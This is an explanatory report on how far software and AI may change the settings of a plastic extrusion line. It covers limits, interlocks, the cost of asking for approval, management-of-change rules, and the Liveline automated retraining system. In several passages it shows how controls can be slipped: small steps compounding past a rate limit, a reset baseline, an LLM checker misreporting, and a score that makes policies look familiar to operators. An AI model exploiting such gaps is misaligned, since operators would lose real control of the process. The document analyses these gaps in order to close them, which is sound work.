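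| Test | Barrel temperature | Line speed | Width-gauge offset | Speed limit with guard open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a bad value | Scrap, possibly burnt plastic in the barrel | Scrap | Weeks of narrow strip sold as good | Loss of a hand |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, once the barrel heats or cools | Yes, almost at once | The offset can, the deliveries can't | No |
| When does an error show? | Typically within the hour | Within minutes | At the next check with the steel block, or when a customer complains | Perhaps only at the accident |
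| Is there time to ask? | Usually | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Validated range | From trials with each material | From trials with each product | None, since the right offset depends on the gauge's current error | A maximum set by the safety engineer |
| What the software may do | Change it within the range and ask beyond it | Change it within tight limits | Propose a value for a person to check against the block | Read it only |

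The verdicts apply only to this line. A plant making medical tubing might well want a person to approve every temperature change, because overheating can weaken the plastic without changing the tubing's width.

### Limits the software cannot cross

If software may change the line speed only "within tight limits", something must enforce those limits. The simplest device is a range clamp, which replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted one. If the permitted range is 9.5 to 10.5 metres a minute and the software outputs 14, the clamp sends 10.5 to the drive.

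A system can also refuse the request. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which language-model agents propose actions for a chemical plant, the interface rejects an out-of-range setpoint and returns it for correction. A refusal signals a problem to the software and to anyone reading the log, while silently moving the value to the nearest limit may hide an absurd request. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of managing such systems, proposes counting how often the software hits its limits and treating a rising count as a warning.

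The check should sit in the controller, where the AI cannot alter it. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) instead assigns it to a second language-model agent, which must use a validation tool to verify that two heater outputs lie between 0 and 30, then answer True or False. Even if the tool compares the numbers correctly, the agent still has to call it and report the result correctly. A line of ordinary controller code can cap the output at 30 without relying on a language model.

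Strict checks need not make software less useful. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) compared an agent whose actions had to pass validation with one that had freer access. The restricted agent completed 23 of 25 tasks, while the other completed 17 and made two unsafe changes. The comparison used only 25 tasks, all in business software, so it is weak evidence of what would happen in a factory.

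A range check also doesn't guarantee that a change is safe or useful. *OperAItor* explains that passing its check means only that the system can carry out the request, which may still fail to help or may even trip the plant's protection. One reason is that settings interact. Separate limits on temperature and screw speed allow the hottest barrel with the slowest screw, which may burn the plastic. Ten settings have 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of highest and lowest values, and it's unlikely that anyone has tried them all. If engineers know that a combination is bad, they can add a rule for it, such as a lower maximum temperature at low screw speeds.

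A rate limit caps how far a setting may move in one step or in a given time. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent at a test plant that dries air with commercial equipment of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. Any agent allowed to change setpoints there must do so through the plant's software, which checks absolute limits, the size of the step, the total change per hour, the cumulative change and the waiting time since the last change. If the command passes, the software writes the value and reads it back. It records every command, whether accepted or refused. The waiting time matters on slow equipment. If a barrel takes twenty minutes to respond, software that acts every five minutes will have made three more changes before the full effect of the first appears.

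The cumulative limit is needed because small steps compound. After n increases of a fraction s each, a setting has grown by

(1 + s)ⁿ − 1

Twenty rises of 1% compound to 1.01²⁰ − 1, or about 22%, which takes the line from 10 to 12.2 metres a minute without any step breaking the 1% limit. By the rough calculation used earlier, the strip would then be about 18.1 mm wide. A range clamp would eventually stop the climb, but its range may be wide if the same line makes many different profiles.

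The limit on changes to a setting has to be measured from the last value a person approved, and the software must not be able to reset that value. If the limit is instead 2% a day from the previous day's value, the software can move the setting by about 22% in ten days.

A dead band makes the controller ignore small deviations, which protects the process from the needless corrections that Deming's funnel demonstrates. With the scatter assumed earlier, a controller with a dead band of 0.13 mm either side of the target would make no correction on about 19 out of 20 runs of a healthy line. However, it would also respond more slowly to real shifts. After a shift of 0.10 mm, only about one run in three would fall outside the band, so the controller would typically take a few runs to react.

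A change can also have an expiry time. Suppose the software lowers the barrel temperature by 3 °C for an unusual lot of plastic. The lower setting may stay for months after the lot runs out. If the change is set to expire at the end of the shift, the old temperature returns unless somebody renews the change. The operator needs a warning beforehand, because returning to the old temperature while the unusual lot is still running would make scrap.

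### When the software has to let go

A fallback controller needs to be designed as carefully as the AI it replaces. It should start from the current speed, since a sudden jump to a stored value could tear the strip. It also needs a reliable measurement. A PID loop that takes over from an AI that malfunctions will hold the width, unless the malfunction came from a failed gauge. It is then safer to hold the last good speed and call the operator. No automatic controller had ever managed the column at Yokkaichi, so falling back there presumably meant that operators went back to moving the valves themselves.

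A system can hand control to a person in stages. In *Assured autonomy*, crossing a hard threshold first narrows what the system may do. Repeated breaches return the system to a more conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each action. The thresholds are a compromise between missed problems, false alarms, slow detection and reviewers' workload.

Most designs pass unfamiliar situations to a person or stop the plant. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) disputes that this is necessary. It places a reasoning model above the ordinary control loops, where it may move setpoints within validated limits, switch on protective equipment, run procedures that people have audited in advance, shut the plant down, or do nothing. The paper concludes that the model can make decisions in conditions the process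 was not designed for. But the tests used the Tennessee Eastman process, a benchmark simulation of a chemical plant, and the model could try an action on a simulator before choosing it. A real plant with a fault may differ from its simulator in unknown ways.

None of these arrangements should cover interlocks. The AI may read whether the guard is open, but it should have no means of writing to the safety controller that limits the speed. It may reasonably be allowed to request a stop, as long as it cannot cancel one or raise the speed limit. Even stopping needs some care, because a stop that is harmless during a product changeover can do damage in the middle of a time-sensitive process.

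### When asking is worth the cost

Software may change some settings freely and may never touch others. For many settings in between, asking makes sense only if the stakes are high enough. As a starting point, asking is worthwhile when p × c × L is greater than K, where p is the chance that a proposed change is bad, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad change, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and K is the cost of the delay and the review.

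Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is p(1 − c)L + K, because some bad changes get through and every review costs something. Asking is worthwhile when the second figure is smaller than the first, which means when

p × c × L > K

Take p = 2%, c = 50% and K = 40 euros. If a bad change could cost 20,000 euros, a review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 20,000 = 200 euros on average, well above its cost. If a bad change could cost 1,000 euros, the review saves only 10 euros on average, less than its cost. The review breaks even at a loss of 4,000 euros.

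Technical limits and reviews can partly replace each other. If a tight step limit and a quick alarm lower the maximum cost of a bad speed change from 5,000 to 500 euros, the plant can let the AI change the speed without approval.

The least reliable number in the calculation is usually c, which has to be measured. It may also fall as requests pile up. Manufacturing Today warns that employees who have approved hundreds of accurate recommendations may stop examining them closely. If c drops to 10%, asking is only just worth its cost even when the possible loss is 20,000 euros.

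For changes to the gauge offset, it makes sense to give the reviewer the steel block, which raises c to nearly 100%. A reviewer who sees only the gauge's own readings has almost no chance of catching a bad offset, so c is near zero. It would be a misreading of the formula to conclude from that low value that the machine should not ask.

The formula also leaves out good changes that a reviewer wrongly rejects, though these are easy to add to the cost. Errors that come in groups are harder to deal with. If the software has the sign of the gain wrong, its next twenty changes will all be bad, and catching the first one avoids the loss from all twenty.

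The formula's most serious omission is injury. Suppose someone valued the loss of a hand at a million euros and put the chance of a bad guard-speed setting at one in 100,000. With c at 50%, a review would save 5 euros on average, so the formula would let the software change the limit without asking in order to save 40 euros. The plant would keep that saving while a worker bore the risk. Estimates of p are also hard to trust when the event is rare. The safety engineer and the interlock should control settings that could injure someone, and the law sets further limits.

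### Is the operator's range good enough for software?

Some suppliers think most human approval of setting changes is unnecessary. Andrew Waycott is president of TwinThread, whose software optimises production lines. In an interview with the trade site IIoT World at the 2026 Hannover Messe trade fair, he argued that control systems already block dangerous setpoints, so a plant that trusts an operator to make any change within those limits can trust a model to do the same. The article says that some TwinThread customers have run quality optimisation in closed-loop mode for five years, with nobody adjusting the setpoints. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures on failures.

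The argument has some force, because software doesn't get tired and people working within permitted limits can make a process worse by overcorrecting it. A hard limit also works equally well whether a person or software enters the setting.

However, limits written for a person depend on that person's pace. The IIoT World article says that an operator adjusts about once an hour and waits for the result, while the AI adjusts continuously. With a step limit of 1%, an operator making hourly changes can raise the line speed by about 8% in an eight-hour shift. Software making one change a minute can raise it by 22% in twenty minutes. Both stay within the limit, but the operator has an hour after each step to notice that the strip is getting thinner.

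The limits also depend on human judgement. A control screen might accept a barrel temperature of 210 °C because one material needs it, and everyone on the shift knows not to use it for the others. The software would allow it for all of them. Leonor Marques of Critical Manufacturing, a supplier of production-management software, makes the related point in Manufacturing Today that sensor values alone don't show which product the line is making or how the equipment is configured.

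A software mistake can also spread further than an operator's bad habit, which mostly stays local. TwinThread promotes sharing what a model learns on one line with similar lines elsewhere. If the model learns something wrong, all of those lines may receive it.

So Waycott is right about the hazards that existing limits block. Operators used to guard against the others through their pace and knowledge, and the plant has to replace that protection with written rules that set a waiting time, a cumulative limit and a separate range for each material. None of these is expensive, and they bring his claim much closer to being true.

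Requiring approval for every change isn't workable. If software proposes a change every minute and each review takes two minutes, an hour of production creates two hours of reviewing. Panigrahi says in the Vision Systems Design interview that operators are already becoming the bottleneck in many systems. He and Waycott both have products to sell, but the calculation holds regardless of their interests.

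### From advice to control

Suppliers generally recommend that plants hand over control in stages. Yokogawa's *Symbiotic autonomy in the process industry* says that moving directly to autonomous operation is very difficult. Imubit, which sells AI that writes setpoints to plant control systems, describes three stages. Operators first evaluate the software's recommendations. The software then makes changes within bounds that the operators define, and finally it runs autonomously within a validated operating envelope. Imubit advises keeping the existing controls in place beneath the AI at every stage, so that the plant keeps working if the AI fails.

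In April, Sight Machine (2026) previewed a more selective handover, using "crews" of AI agents for factories. The agents begin by analysing and recommending, and the manufacturer can later let them control specific settings or steps. This suits the extrusion line, where line speed may be ready for closed-loop mode years before the gauge offset, which may never be ready.

Products already on sale give AI different degrees of autonomy. ABB's *Solving Today's Operational Challenges with Autonomous-Ready Solutions* describes its Augmented Operator as decision support for the control room. The trade-fair organiser POWTECH TECHNOPHARM (2026) reports that AI controls a polyester plant at Covestro's site in Dormagen, although the word "controls" doesn't specify which settings it may change. HighByte, whose software prepares factory data for other programs, offers manual, AI-assisted and autonomous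 modes for configuration work, which is different from choosing setpoints. HighByte's chief technology officer, Aron Semle, said of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it", in IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, which HighByte sponsored.

These descriptions barely cover how much evidence a plant needs before it moves up a stage, but the ask-first rule gives a rough answer. With c = 50%, K = 40 euros and a possible loss of 20,000 euros, asking stops being worthwhile when p falls below 0.4%. If the software makes n recommendations and none is bad, we can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/n. Showing that p is below 0.4% therefore takes about 750 recommendations in a row with no bad ones, or about eight days of continuous running at one recommendation every 15 minutes.

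Eight days is too short in practice, because the calculation assumes that every recommendation is an independent trial under the same conditions. At Yokkaichi, where operators reviewed recommendations for six months, a week of dry weather would not have shown how the policy handles snow. The count also needs to include the proposals that operators rejected. If a plant counts only the accepted changes, it measures the combined performance of the software and its reviewers, but the reviewers will be gone in closed-loop mode. Even a long advisory period can't show how the software handles the results of its own uncorrected decisions, which is a good reason to start closed-loop mode with narrow limits and widen them later.

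Manufacturing Today argues that a system should also lose authority automatically when the data, the production conditions or the model's behaviour change, and that success at one kind of decision doesn't justify autonomy in another. On the extrusion line, software that had been changing the line speed on its own could return to advisory mode when a new grade of plastic is introduced. The operator would then approve speed changes until the software had built up a record with that material.

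## Who approves a change to the process?

An operator who accepts a new line speed makes a small decision within limits that someone else set. Changing those limits is a larger decision, and factories had a procedure for it, called change control, long before software began to propose changes. The plant reviews, authorises and records a change to its process before anyone carries it out. The procedure can be the same whether an engineer or software proposes the change.

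### The pipe at Flixborough

The chemical works at Flixborough, England, made a raw material for nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through a row of six reactors. In March 1974 staff found a crack in the fifth reactor, so they removed it and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which let the plant restart within days. The official inquiry found that nobody had calculated whether the bent pipe and its flexible joints could withstand the forces on them. The only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. The works engineer had left earlier that year, and the company had not yet replaced him. On 1 June, by the inquiry's account, the pipe gave way. The escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people.

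The plant had run with that pipe for two months, so normal production did not prove that the change was sound. The staff had dealt with the immediate problem of restarting production, and no procedure required them to find someone qualified to check the pipe first.

### What a chemical plant has to settle beforehand

In process safety, change control is called "management of change". US law has required it since 1992 at plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals (29 CFR 1910.119(l)). *Management of Change* (2004), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, reproduces the opening of the rule, which requires employers to have written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process.

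The Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change*, a state rule that parallels the federal one, lists five points to settle before any change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any modifications to operating procedures, the time it needs, and the authorisation it requires. The employer must also inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects. The federal rule requires this before the affected part of the process starts up. The rule lets the employer decide who authorises each change, so a plant can complete the paperwork and still give the decision to the wrong person.

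A "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification, is exempt from review, as when a pump is replaced with another of the same specification. The exemption is risky for software because a new version of a controller may have the same inputs, outputs and screen as the old one but respond differently to the same readings. It would be a replacement in kind only if the specification fixed how the controller behaves, and such a specification is very hard to write for a neural network.

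A non-mandatory appendix to the federal rule explains that operators may adjust the process freely within the temperature, pressure and flow limits in their operating procedures, but that running outside those limits needs a review. The appendix also recommends a time limit on temporary changes, because they tend to become permanent. A line that makes window seals would normally fall outside the rule. However, *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, argues that management of change matters well beyond refineries and chemical plants.

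### Medicines and the design space

A medicine maker needs its regulator's agreement to many process changes, which can take months. Guideline Q8 from ICH, a council of medicines regulators and drug companies, describes how a manufacturer can need fewer of these agreements by using a design space. This is the set of combinations of material properties and process settings that the manufacturer has shown to give acceptable quality. The manufacturer proposes the design space and the regulator assesses it. Once it is approved, moving within it is not a regulatory change, but moving outside it normally is. Changing the boundary also generally involves the regulator, according to ISPE, an industry body for pharmaceutical engineering.

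ICH's later guideline, Q12, illustrates this with a powder blender. A company that knows little about its process registers a speed of 20 rpm and a time of 20 minutes, and must notify the regulator if it changes either. FDA (2021), the US regulator's edition of the accompanying annexes, equates this type of notice with its "CBE 30", which a company files 30 days before shipping the product. A company that has studied speed and time together can register a design space of 10 to 20 rpm and 15 to 25 minutes, and change the settings freely within it. In the most flexible version, the company gives 15 rpm and 20 minutes as typical values and need not report changes to them, because it commits to a measured result, the evenness of the blend.

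Approving results instead of settings would suit a learning controller very well, because the settings could still change. But the plant would then rely on its measurements to catch bad product. On the extrusion line, a wrong gauge offset would make a whole night's narrow strip look acceptable, and measuring width wouldn't detect burnt plastic. A plant that approves results therefore needs stricter control of its gauges and a measurement for each way the product can fail.

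### Models that keep learning

From July to October 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, consulted on *Annex 22*, a draft annex on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. The draft applies to models with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that are both static, meaning they do not adapt during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Large language models and models that keep learning during use "should not be used" in such critical work.

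Before a permitted model goes into operation, the manufacturer must put the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control. After any later change, even to the physical objects the model takes as input, the manufacturer must decide whether to retest the model and justify any decision not to. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To show that, the plant must know how well its people do the job today, which many plants have never measured.

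If the draft annex applied to chemical plants, the policy at Yokkaichi would be static between retrainings, but a Bayesian optimiser that refits its model after every trial would not be. The draft does not settle how to classify the run-to-run controller. The controller updates its estimate after every run, but an engineer wrote its formula, and the annex is about models that got their abilities from training.

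Its future is also uncertain. The European Medicines Agency's notes of a February meeting (EMA, 2026) report about 1,300 comments and give the end of the year as the expected date for a final text. By June, the expected date had moved to early 2027 (EMA, *Final Minutes*, 2026), and in November the annex was still a draft. ISPE has challenged the exclusion of learning models, asking for dynamic models to be allowed in critical work after rigorous evaluation. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the announcement of a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, includes the questions of how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. For now, the general annex on computerised systems covers AI in EU medicine plants. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, that annex was last substantively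 updated in 2011.

In the United States, FDA's position sounds stricter. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes an April warning letter that requires an authorised person in the firm's quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Applied literally to a production line, this would require a signature for every setpoint and rule out closed-loop mode. But the firm had used AI to write its product specifications, procedures and production records, so the letter is weak evidence of how FDA would treat a controller. A manufacturer might reasonably argue that its quality unit had already cleared the controller and its range, but it is unclear whether FDA would accept that argument.

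### When the customer has to agree

In car manufacturing, outside approval comes from the customer. IATF 16949, the quality standard that most large car makers require their suppliers to follow, requires a supplier to validate process changes before making them. If the customer requires it, the supplier must also notify the customer of a planned change and get documented approval first.

Approval usually goes through the production part approval process, or PPAP. The supplier makes parts on the real line at the normal production rate, then submits samples, measurements, a study of the gauges' error, and a control plan for controlling and checking the process. The customer's approval covers the parts as made by that process. If the extrusion line made door seals for a car, the supplier could normally adjust the haul-off speed within the control plan without telling anyone. It would normally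 have to notify the customer if it moved the line to another factory or adopted a new inspection technique.

Car makers add their own requirements to the standard, so it depends on the customer whether a supplier must report that software now chooses the haul-off speed. A supplier would do well to ask before the handover, because an unreported change can put the whole approval in doubt.

### Approving a range once

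Chemical plants, medicine makers and car-parts suppliers have arrived at much the same method. Someone with authority examines the evidence and approves a range, and the settings can then change within it without further approval. This is also the most practical way to supervise software that makes a change every minute, because one careful decision about a range can replace thousands of hurried decisions about single values.

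The decision about the range then matters far more than any single approval, so the plant should choose its approver carefully. On the extrusion line, the process engineer would propose the range from trials with each material, and quality staff would approve it. The safety engineer would have to agree to anything that could affect the guards. Manufacturing Today recommends that each type of decision have a named owner who stays responsible even when software does most of the routine work.

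The software may collect evidence and propose a wider range, but the approver decides. Whenever the best score lies at the edge of the current range, a setting outside it might score better, so the optimiser can keep proposing extensions. Small extensions add up, so the approver needs to compare each one with the original trials.

### Two settings that move together

Most plants find their ranges by changing one setting at a time and holding the rest steady. A small calculation shows how this can go wrong. Let v be the haul-off speed and q the extruder's output of melt, both in percent above normal. Slowing the output thins the strip just as speeding up the haul-off does, so by the rough estimate used earlier

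width = 20.00 − 0.1·(v − q)

An engineer varies the haul-off speed alone and finds that the average width stays within the customer's limits for changes of up to 2% in either direction. Varying the extruder output alone gives the same range. Both trials are sound, and the plant approves both ranges. The software then runs the haul-off 2% fast and the extruder 2% slow. Each setting is within its approved range, but the strip is 19.60 mm wide, twice as far from the target as the customer allows. A quarter of the combinations that the two ranges permit put the average width outside the limits.

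The limit that the width really requires is

−2 ≤ v − q ≤ 2

This rule excludes the bad combinations and allows some good ones that the separate ranges exclude. With both settings raised by 3%, the width is still 20.00 mm, although the plant would need a trial to check that the strip still cools properly at that speed. The two effects in this example add up. If they interact, as when a hot barrel burns plastic only when the plastic moves slowly, changing one setting at a time may not reveal the problem.

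FDA's *Q8, Q9, and Q10 Questions and Answers (R5)* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for medicines. Combining acceptable ranges found by varying one setting at a time does not create a design space, because the experiments may have missed interactions between settings. Manufacturers may still use such ranges, but may not call them a design space. FDA does not expect them to study every combination, as long as they justify their choice with a risk assessment. It also cautions that records from a process that has always run within narrow limits may not reveal the interactions, so the manufacturer may need further experiments. A model trained on those records may miss the same interactions, so a wider range still needs a trial even if the model predicts with high confidence that it is acceptable.

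A separate permitted range for each setting has worked fairly well with human operators, who tend to change one setting and leave the others near normal. An optimiser can change several settings at once, and it will move them all to the limits of their ranges if that improves the score. Software scored on saving plastic, for example, would run the haul-off as fast and the extruder as slowly as the ranges allow.

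### When the software is the change

Under the US process-safety rule, a plant that hands its settings over to software would struggle to argue that its process is unchanged, even if the ranges stay the same. The handover alters both the technology and the operating procedures, and the rule's appendix counts revisions to computer programs as equipment changes. For medicines, the FDA describes the control strategy as the mechanism that keeps a process inside its design space. Software that chooses the settings becomes part of that mechanism, so the manufacturer has changed its control strategy even if every value stays within the approved region.

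Using AI software at a new site can also count as a change, even if nobody alters the software. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an unnamed client whose AI tool rated the risk of quality incidents. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and the client also used it at a packaging site. There it didn't find the words it looked for, such as "sterile", so it rated every incident medium or low, including some that should have been high. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked plausible by itself. Reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings.

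The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data. A procedure triggered only by new software versions would have missed the problem, because both sites ran the same version. For the same reason, copying the width controller to a second extruder should count as a change, even if the two machines look identical.

A model that keeps learning presents the opposite difficulty, because it changes constantly. Engineers can review a new version every few months, but they can't meet after every run. One answer is to approve limits on what the software learns as well as on what it does. In the run-to-run controller, for instance, the plant could keep the estimate a between 19.80 and 20.20 mm and fix the gain g, whose sign must never reverse. If the estimate reached either limit, the controller would stop updating it and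 alert an engineer. This works because the controller learns only one number, which has a clear meaning. A neural network has thousands of learned numbers with no clear meaning, so the plant would have to freeze it and test each new version as a whole.

### A request that someone can judge

A person still has to decide on changes outside the approved range, and how well they decide depends a good deal on what they see. In HighByte's AI-assisted mode, described in IIoT World's sponsored article, the operator accepts or rejects each proposed change, much as programmers review changes to code. Programmers normally see the old and new lines together, and showing operators the old and new machine settings together would be a good start.

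The request below is an invented example. The approved range for the barrel temperature is 185 to 195 °C, and the software requests a temperature above that range because the batch of plastic is stiff.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old and new value | 190 °C now, 198 °C proposed, 3 °C above the approved range |
| Reason | Melt pressure has risen 6% since the new lot started |
| Evidence | Pressure record for the last eight hours; two earlier stiff lots that ran well at 195 °C; no run above 195 °C |
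| Predicted effect | Pressure returns to normal, width stays at 20.00 mm |
| Uncertainty | Width could move by 0.08 mm either way; risk of burnt plastic unknown above 195 °C |
| Way back | Return to 190 °C, about 20 minutes; set aside the strip made meanwhile |
| Expiry | End of this lot, or 06:00 on Friday if that comes sooner |
| Approver | Process engineer on duty, by name; shift operator informed |

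Much of the request follows the five points in the process-safety rule. The reason and evidence give the technical basis, the expiry gives the time period, and the last line gives the authorisation. If the change affects safety or an operating procedure, the request should state how. The uncertainty needs a separate line because a program can produce a precise number for conditions it has no data on. For the proposed 198 °C, the most useful entry may be "no run above 195 °C", which shows that this temperature is untested. The engineer might well choose 195 °C instead, which is inside the range and needs no exception.

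The approver must be able to check the evidence. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the optimiser arrived at 198, so the request should link to the readings. For the gauge offset, the evidence must also include a measurement from outside the loop. For example, the soft sensor recommended an offset of +0.20 mm after somebody had cleaned the gauge's window. A compulsory field for the steel block's reading on the request form would have stopped that request, because the clean gauge shows 20.00 mm with the block in place and needs no correction.

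A request to change a setting should expire. If the software sends a request at 2 a.m. because a lot of material is stiff, and the engineer answers at 9 a.m., that lot may already have run out. The system should then cancel the request or recalculate the value. After an approval, it should apply exactly the value the engineer saw.

### When to ask for a second signature

A second signature helps only if the second person catches bad changes that the first one missed. Call the chance of that d, and let K₂ be the cost of the extra delay and work. With p, c and L as before, the second signature is worth having when

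p × (1 − c) × d × L > K₂

With the earlier figures (p = 2%, c = 50% and a cost of 40 euros per review), one signature paid for itself once a bad change could cost more than 4,000 euros. If the second reviewer is just as good and judges independently, d is also 50% and the threshold is 8,000 euros. But two people who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things, and if d is only 10%, the threshold rises to 40,000 euros. If waiting for the day shift costs 400 euros, the possible loss has to exceed 80,000 euros even with an independent reviewer.

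Requiring a second approval can let more bad changes through if each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 50% of bad changes, but only 40% when they know a colleague will also check. If the colleague catches 10% of those the first reviewer misses, together they catch 46%.

The second person should therefore bring different knowledge or make a separate check. Draft Annex 22 has a similar rule for small organisations that test their own models. Someone who may have seen the test data may help train the model only when paired with a colleague who has not. On the extrusion line, a maintenance technician could check a new gauge offset against the steel block while a quality inspector measures a cut piece of strip by hand. Widening the temperature range should also need two signatures, from the process engineer and the quality department, because thousands of later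 changes will rely on it and a day's delay seldom matters. A single temperature change inside the range should need no signature. The operator should also be able to return to the last approved value for the same material at once, without a signature.

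## Who signs off a retrained model, and the people who supervise it?

Freezing a neural network and testing each new version as a whole is manageable when a new version arrives once or twice a year. Liveline's system for polymer lines can produce several a week, and software decides which of them go into production. A paper by Gu and colleagues, accepted for a 2026 engineering conference, describes how the software decides. Liveline funded the work, and Cooper Standard (2023), a car-parts maker, lists Liveline as its wholly owned subsidiary. Cooper Standard also makes door seals on lines of this kind, so one of the software's users owns the company that sells it.

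### How Liveline retrains its models

Each product on each line has its own pair of models. The physics model takes the last 120 time steps of sensor signals and predicts the next 30 steps of results such as part dimensions. The control policy uses it as a simulator for reinforcement learning. A plant making 20 products on 10 lines would need 200 pairs, which Gu and colleagues consider too many for people to maintain by hand. The software therefore runs a cycle of seven stages:

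1. It extracts sensor data, removes outliers and checks whether the data are good enough to train on.
2. It trains several versions of the physics model, using different types of neural network.
3. It backtests them, which means comparing their predictions with recorded production runs that it held back from training, and keeps the best. If none passes, it selects new data and tries once more. After a second failure it gives up and leaves the PID controller in charge.
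4. It trains several versions of the control policy against the winning physics model, using different learning algorithms.
5. It backtests the policies and keeps the best. If none passes, the PID controller again takes charge.
6. It installs the winner on a controller beside the line.
7. It watches for drift. Once a week, a program called the Conductor decides which models need retraining.

The Conductor starts retraining when performance falls past a threshold, when someone replaces or services equipment, or when enough new data accumulate. A retrained model must beat the one in use and meet fixed thresholds. The data check tests whether the records include both good product and product near the limits, since a model trained only on perfect product would never learn where the limits are. The check rejects 8–12% of data packages.

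According to Gu and colleagues, the system has been in production since 2023 and manages over 200 pairs on 10 lines. It averages 3.2 retraining cycles per product per quarter, 68% of them after equipment or process changes and 32% after a drop in performance. Of the retrained models, 78% pass their backtests. The company attributes no safety incidents to the models.

The whole cycle runs "without human intervention", but experts choose the weights in the reward for each product, and each plant has its own thresholds for retraining.

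### What the reported gains mean

Liveline measures its success with the process capability index, Cpk, which compares the spread of a product with the customer's limits:

Cpk = the smaller of (U − μ)/3σ and (μ − L)/3σ

Here U and L are the upper and lower limits, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. On the extrusion line, 3σ was 0.20 mm. With the average at 20.00 mm, both fractions are 0.20/0.20, so Cpk is 1.0. If the average drops to 19.90 mm, the fractions become 1.5 and 0.5, so Cpk falls to 0.5 and about 7% of the strip is too narrow.

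NIST's *What is Process Capability?* recommends a Cpk of at least 1.0. For a centred, normally distributed process, it lists reject rates of 0.27% at a Cpk of 1.00, 64 per million at 1.33, and 2 per billion at 2.00. Cpk is reliable only if the gauge is accurate. If the gauge were offset 0.25 mm too high, the Cpk calculated from the records would still be 1.0, but the true value would be −0.25 because the average strip would be outside the limits.

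| Control | Average Cpk | Gain over "uncontrolled" | Gain over PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncontrolled" | 2.63 | – | – |
| Tuned PID | 3.05 | 16% | – |
| Learned policy | 3.37–3.81 | 28–45% | 10–25% |

Gu and colleagues put the 28–45% gain in their abstract, but the 10–25% gain over PID is more informative, because the plants already had tuned PID. Even from that gain, we can infer little about scrap, because a process with a Cpk of 2.63 that met NIST's assumptions would already make practically no rejects. Yet the same comparison lists constraint violations of 7% for one of the three kinds of control, which is hard to reconcile with any of these values. One possible explanation is that a poor dimension was averaged with several excellent ones.

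The figures also depend on simulation. The "uncontrolled" baseline is the physics model's prediction of what the recorded setpoints would produce. Gu and colleagues compare all three kinds of control on identical production runs, but each run can happen only once, so at least one of the other two results must also be simulated. A simulator usually leaves out some of the random scatter of a real line, which raises Cpk. It may also overstate how well a policy trained on it performs.

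Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their figures come from one company's polymer plants and from internal dashboards that no outsider has audited. The paper is therefore good evidence that a company can retrain hundreds of models automatically, but weak evidence of how much the product improves.

### Rewarding a policy for behaving like an operator

To choose among candidate policies, Liveline's software gives each one a score:

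S = 0.3·R + 0.2·Cpk − 0.5·|Δ|

R is the total reward, Cpk is averaged over the product's measurements, and Δ is the average difference between the setpoints the policy suggests and those in the plant's records. Gu and colleagues call the last part the operator-trust term. They reason that a policy is of no use if operators keep overriding it, however good it is in theory. They chose the three weights at one plant, using data on which policies its operators had accepted.

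During a six-month trial without the term at one plant, operators overrode 23% of the policies, although every policy had met the thresholds for accuracy and Cpk.

The 23% override rate is less reliable than it looks. Gu and colleagues say they evaluated 15 policies, but no whole number of policies out of 15 gives 23% (3 is 20% and 4 is 27%). The percentage may be an average over time, or a share of something other than policies, but they don't explain it. If operators did override 3 or 4 of the 15, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 55%. The paper also gives no override rate with the term switched on, so readers can't calculate how much difference the term made.

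Another problem is that the formula averages the differences before it drops their signs, so they can cancel. A policy that runs the haul-off 2% faster than the operators did half the time and 2% slower the other half has a Δ of zero, while a policy that always runs it 0.5% faster is penalized. Differences between settings can also cancel. Running the haul-off 2% fast and the extruder 2% slow averages out to zero, although by the earlier calculation it makes the strip 0.40 mm too narrow. The other two terms would penalize that policy, but the trust term would not. Dropping the sign of each difference before averaging would fix both faults.

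The term that Gu and colleagues call a gate is a penalty in their formula, and gains elsewhere in a policy's score can outweigh it. Their data pipeline scales signals from 0 to 1. If Δ uses the same scale, a policy that departs from past practice by a tenth of the full range loses 0.05 points, which raising Cpk by 0.25 would offset. When Cpk is already above 3, that increase has almost no effect on rejects.

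There is still a decent case for keeping policies close to past practice. The model has the most data on past practice, so its predictions are more reliable there. Operators may also spot faults more easily in a policy whose normal behaviour they recognise.

But operators will find less to object to in a policy that resembles their own practice, and that doesn't mean they are supervising it better. If they tend to overcorrect, a policy that copies them will overcorrect too, and they will probably approve it. Overrides can also be right, so the 23% figure would be much more informative if someone independent had checked whether the overridden policies were sound. If they were, the operators needed training; if not, the thresholds had missed a problem that a term reducing overrides would have hidden.

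Operators at Yokkaichi reviewed the policy's advice for six months. Sakura told Control Global that this helped them understand and trust it.

### What a human signature would add

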